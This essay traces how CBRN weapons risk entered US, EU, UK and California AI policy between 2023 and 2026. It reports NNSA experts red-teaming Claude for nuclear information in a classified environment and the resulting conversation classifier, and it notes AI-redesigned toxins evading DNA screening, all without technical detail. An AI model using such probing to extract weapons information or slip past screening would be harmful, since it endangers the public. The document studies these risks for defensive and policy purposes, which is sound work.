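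Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, said on the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that the president had asked the department to look at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. She said the secretary gave the job to her office because it had the department's specialists. Before that, the office had mostly equipped and trained police, border and coastguard officers who might have to detect such weapons.

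The president's task covered all four kinds of weapon, but Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that her staff concentrated on chemical and biological ones because AI was further along in those fields and some models had already absorbed public information about them. The Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. So the specialists did not think AI had made all four threats equally pressing.

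The offices cannot fully explain the use of the CBRN category, because OpenAI had used it in March 2023, seven months before the order. But OpenAI took its definition from NATO, so the category came from the security field either way. The offices also don't explain why the order focuses especially on biological weapons, which the CBRN label does not single out. That focus fits the work of biosecurity specialists and the companies' tests much better.

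The office also had a stake in the subject. Congress nearly let the office's legal authority lapse in late 2023, while its staff were working on the AI report, and Callahan said the report demonstrated her office's "value proposition". Critics usually look for this motive in companies, but a government office at risk of closure also benefits from having an important new danger to work on.

### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

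Nuclear weapons did get serious attention after the order. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads, began testing Claude. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI developer to work with the agency in this way. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that government experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for such a model.

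An AI company can hire virologists to judge a chatbot's answers about viruses, but it can't easily do the same for nuclear weapons. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. Only people with clearance can judge whether a model's answer contains such information, and they cannot tell the public what they find. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is therefore more likely than any company to have supplied the expertise.

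In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic says that it and the NNSA began to develop safeguards together after a year of testing. The NNSA provided a list of indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two groups, though it can still flag harmless ones by mistake. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that developers tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, to avoid reading customers' messages, and that the NNSA confirmed whether the results were correct.

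By August 2025 the classifier was running on Claude. Anthropic said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum. The published evidence that the classifier works comes from Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published results showing how much a model would help someone who wanted a nuclear weapon, and secrecy rules make it unlikely that either will. The case for putting nuclear weapons on the list therefore still depends on the government's judgement.

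### What the official reviews found

Callahan's office finished its report in April 2024, and the government published it in June. Her staff had spoken to foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks, academics and every major developer of language models. The order had required them to consult AI companies where appropriate, so company views were part of the process from the start. Callahan called the voluntary commitments a "springboard" for the work.

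Any attempt by the companies to use this access to spread alarm had little effect on her. She said AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that she was less worried after working on the report. The physical work remained hard. Axios' *DHS*, a summary of the findings, says some of the chemical and biological models then available often failed or produced made-up results. But the report warned that AI was making it easier to run experiments that design new molecules, which could help attackers.

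According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, her office wanted a standard set of test questions for language models, with thresholds for unacceptable answers, and protection for people who report a hazard. It also proposed criteria for keeping some sensitive data out of the public databases that developers use to train AI. The government would give companies tools to attack private models rather than attack the models itself. The office did not ask for new regulatory powers, and companies could easily accept most of its proposals. But if owners of closed models had steered her office's report, one would expect it to focus on openly downloadable models, and it did not.

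Callahan justified acting early by comparing AI with online advertising, which she had worked on in the early 2000s. Advertisers had made well-meant promises about privacy, but without common standards each company interpreted them differently, and the result was a race to the bottom. She saw the same vagueness in the AI commitments. Some developers had hired chemists and biologists to carry them out, while others relied on their ordinary security teams.

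The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published a paper on the risks of combining AI and biology in January 2024. Its final report, in April 2025, was mainly about competition with China. The commission wanted the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource and complained that China exploited public data while closing off its own, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted. Like the earlier AI commission, it was an official body with links to the technology industry, and Eric Schmidt sat on both.

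The most careful review was the study the order had assigned to the Defense Department, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. It appeared in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order. Fuller reports that the Pentagon paid for it. Michael Imperiale, who had chaired the 2018 committee, co-chaired this one. The committee asked how much biological design tools added to what people could do without them, and reached a different answer for each of three possible misuses.

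| Misuse | What the tools could do in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple molecules | Already possible, but probably a local threat and not an epidemic |
| Making an existing pathogen more dangerous | Limited to modelling some specific traits, for lack of data and because the biology is complex |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | Not possible, and no suitable training data known to exist |

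In all three cases, someone would still have to produce the agent in a laboratory. The tools did not necessarily make that easier, though the committee thought better automated laboratories might.

It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials would watch for specific developments and assess the risk when one occurred. If someone assembled good data linking a virus's genes to its virulence, for example, officials should test whether AI models could use the data to predict or design more dangerous viruses. New data of this kind would serve as the early warning, because models cannot learn such links without it.

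In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that they had used AI to redesign thousands of toxins on a computer, that existing DNA-screening software had missed them, and that they had since patched the software. The committee had said the tools could do this. It had also found that no tool could design a new virus, but within six months of that finding, other scientists had used AI to write the genomes of working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are harmless to people, and the committee had been thinking mainly of pandemics, but its finding was no longer true as a general statement. One item on the committee's list was a model that could "predictably" generate a new virus able to reproduce. Whether these experiments met that condition depends on how many failed designs "predictably" allows.

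Official reviews often rely on evidence from outdated models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. The Future of Life Institute funded the meeting, and congressional staff and officials from the biotechnology commission attended. One participant pointed out that the research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models built in 2022. Some participants warned against overconfidence in either direction, since a model's impressive answers might not lead to anything in a laboratory and current obstacles might not last.

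### Britain, the European Union and California

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on regulating AI, which gave "AI biosecurity risks" as an example of a low-probability, high-impact risk. The reference is brief and unsourced. The white paper came out two weeks after OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 tests and four months before the American commitments, so British officials cannot have taken the idea from the commitments.

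That October, before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Britain published several longer papers. A discussion paper on the most advanced models covered biological and chemical weapons and noted that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. Another, which drew on intelligence assessments, said that AI might help terrorists develop weapons but that the need for physical supplies would probably continue to hinder them. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology but did not mention nuclear weapons. So British officials took the danger seriously without adopting the whole CBRN category, which suggests that the American version owed a lot to how American agencies divide their work.

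The European route is the easiest to trace because the drafters reused earlier wording. On the day Biden signed his order, the G7 group of rich democracies issued a code of conduct for AI developers. Its list of risks closely follows the voluntary commitments of July, with nuclear weapons added. The EU's AI Act of 2024 repeated the list in its introductory text and attributed it to "international approaches". The EU version even matches the G7's punctuation, as both omit the comma after "design" that appears in the American phrase "development, design, acquisition, or use".

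This evidence of copying is stronger than the evidence for any clause of the American order except the one on DNA. A passage in European law derives from a document that AI companies negotiated with the White House and signed, although governments later added the nuclear part. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal contained nothing similar.

The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, made chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting about a thousand participants, including the companies. It explicitly covers both the fear that AI might lower the barriers for malicious people and the fear that it might increase the harm they could do.

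California's law of September 2025 followed a more contentious fight over a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Under that bill, developers could have faced legal action over catastrophes that included mass casualties from CBRN weapons. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest AI companies, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Their opposition makes it less likely that companies planted the weapons clause to protect themselves.

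Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they reported that evidence of AI contributing to CBRN risks had grown, relying partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed about their own models. The law that followed, which Anthropic endorsed, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Campaigners had put the weapons clause on the agenda, but by 2025 the AI companies were supplying much of the evidence for it.

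California's definition has an unusual safeguard against exaggeration, which lets developers exclude information a model provides if people can already find something substantially similar in a source other than an AI model. Legislators wrote a version of the uplift question into law, but it will be hard to decide what counts as similar when the model's contribution is a clear explanation of scattered public facts.

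### What survived the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The concern about weapons persisted anyway, which suggests it did not depend on Biden's officials and their allies.

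The AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Police and soldiers use the abbreviation CBRNE for this list, which adds explosives to CBRN, and this again suggests that the vocabulary came from security officials. The plan also directed CAISI, the renamed AI safety institute, to evaluate leading models for national-security risks.

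On DNA synthesis, the plan went further than Biden had. It kept the funding condition but called for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' word. It also called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. In the Johns Hopkins centre's guide to the plan, Hopkins notes that several provisions match her centre's recommendations. That is some evidence that the centre influenced the plan, but the administration had received more than 10,000 public comments, many of which overlapped.

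The plan shows that the concern did not depend on one party or on the people around Biden. It is weaker evidence that the concern was independent of the AI companies, since they were still involved. In March 2025, Anthropic had sent the new administration recommendations that included government testing of models for national-security risks.

The policy's wording lasted better than the requirements and staff behind it. Companies no longer had to report their test results to the government under the order. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) cites former officials who say that Biden's White House had up to 30 people working on biological security, and that under Trump, at times nobody there worked on it full-time. The people filling in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The Trump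 administration also broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. A White House official did not address the questions about staff, but said the administration was strengthening an inadequate policy it had inherited.

CBRN offices may have supplied the package in 2023. By 2025, officials no longer needed those offices as a source for the category, because they could copy it from an American policy plan, a European code or a Californian law.

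### The Biological Weapons Convention since 2022

The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, has played little part in government AI policy. Its members held their ninth review conference in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the third day, too late to affect the preparations. The members set up a working group on strengthening the convention and agreed to develop a way of reviewing new science, which specialists had wanted for years. These reviews would cover AI, so they were the members' best chance of forming their own collective view of it.

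The Biological Weapons Convention's working group discussed science and technology in August 2023 and came close to a deal in December 2024, but could not get every government to agree, as its rules required. By September 2025 the convention still had no scientific body like the one at the OPCW, whose advisers had written about AI and toxic chemicals seven years earlier. Individual governments and outside experts raised AI in Geneva, but the convention's members never adopted a collective assessment that a national government could have put into law.

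Trump made the most prominent proposal linking AI and the convention in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an "AI verification system that everyone can trust". In 2001, the United States had rejected a verification agreement for the same treaty. Trump gave no details, and such a system would face Ralf Trapp's objection that governments can dismiss results nobody can explain. The proposal treated AI as an aid to inspectors, as at the OPCW in 2017.

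### Washington in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration adopted kinds of AI oversight it had previously rejected, mostly because a new generation of models had proved able to break into computer networks that spring. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026).

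A new executive order followed in June, after a week of reversals that the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* called "flip-flopping" (mattsbiodefense, 2026). Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to them under a voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service says the order stops short of licensing and finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's 2023 order. The new order's main focus is cybersecurity rather than biology, which was the special focus of the 2023 order.

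The issue regained some attention over the summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. The company had hosted more than 50 government experts at a biodefence meeting a year earlier, and was offering officials a special version of its model called Rosalind. Politico had reported a new White House initiative involving the cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Officials had fewer specialists of their own, so they probably depended more on what companies told them than in 2023, when the White House still had a biosecurity team to check a company's claims.

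By then, outside groups were asking for measures that would mainly affect universities and other makers of biological tools. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* called on CAISI to test biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND team was particularly concerned about openly available biological tools and data, including those from universities. It wanted to restrict the most sensitive data to approved scientists and keep most data open. Critics fear that such limits would slow research.
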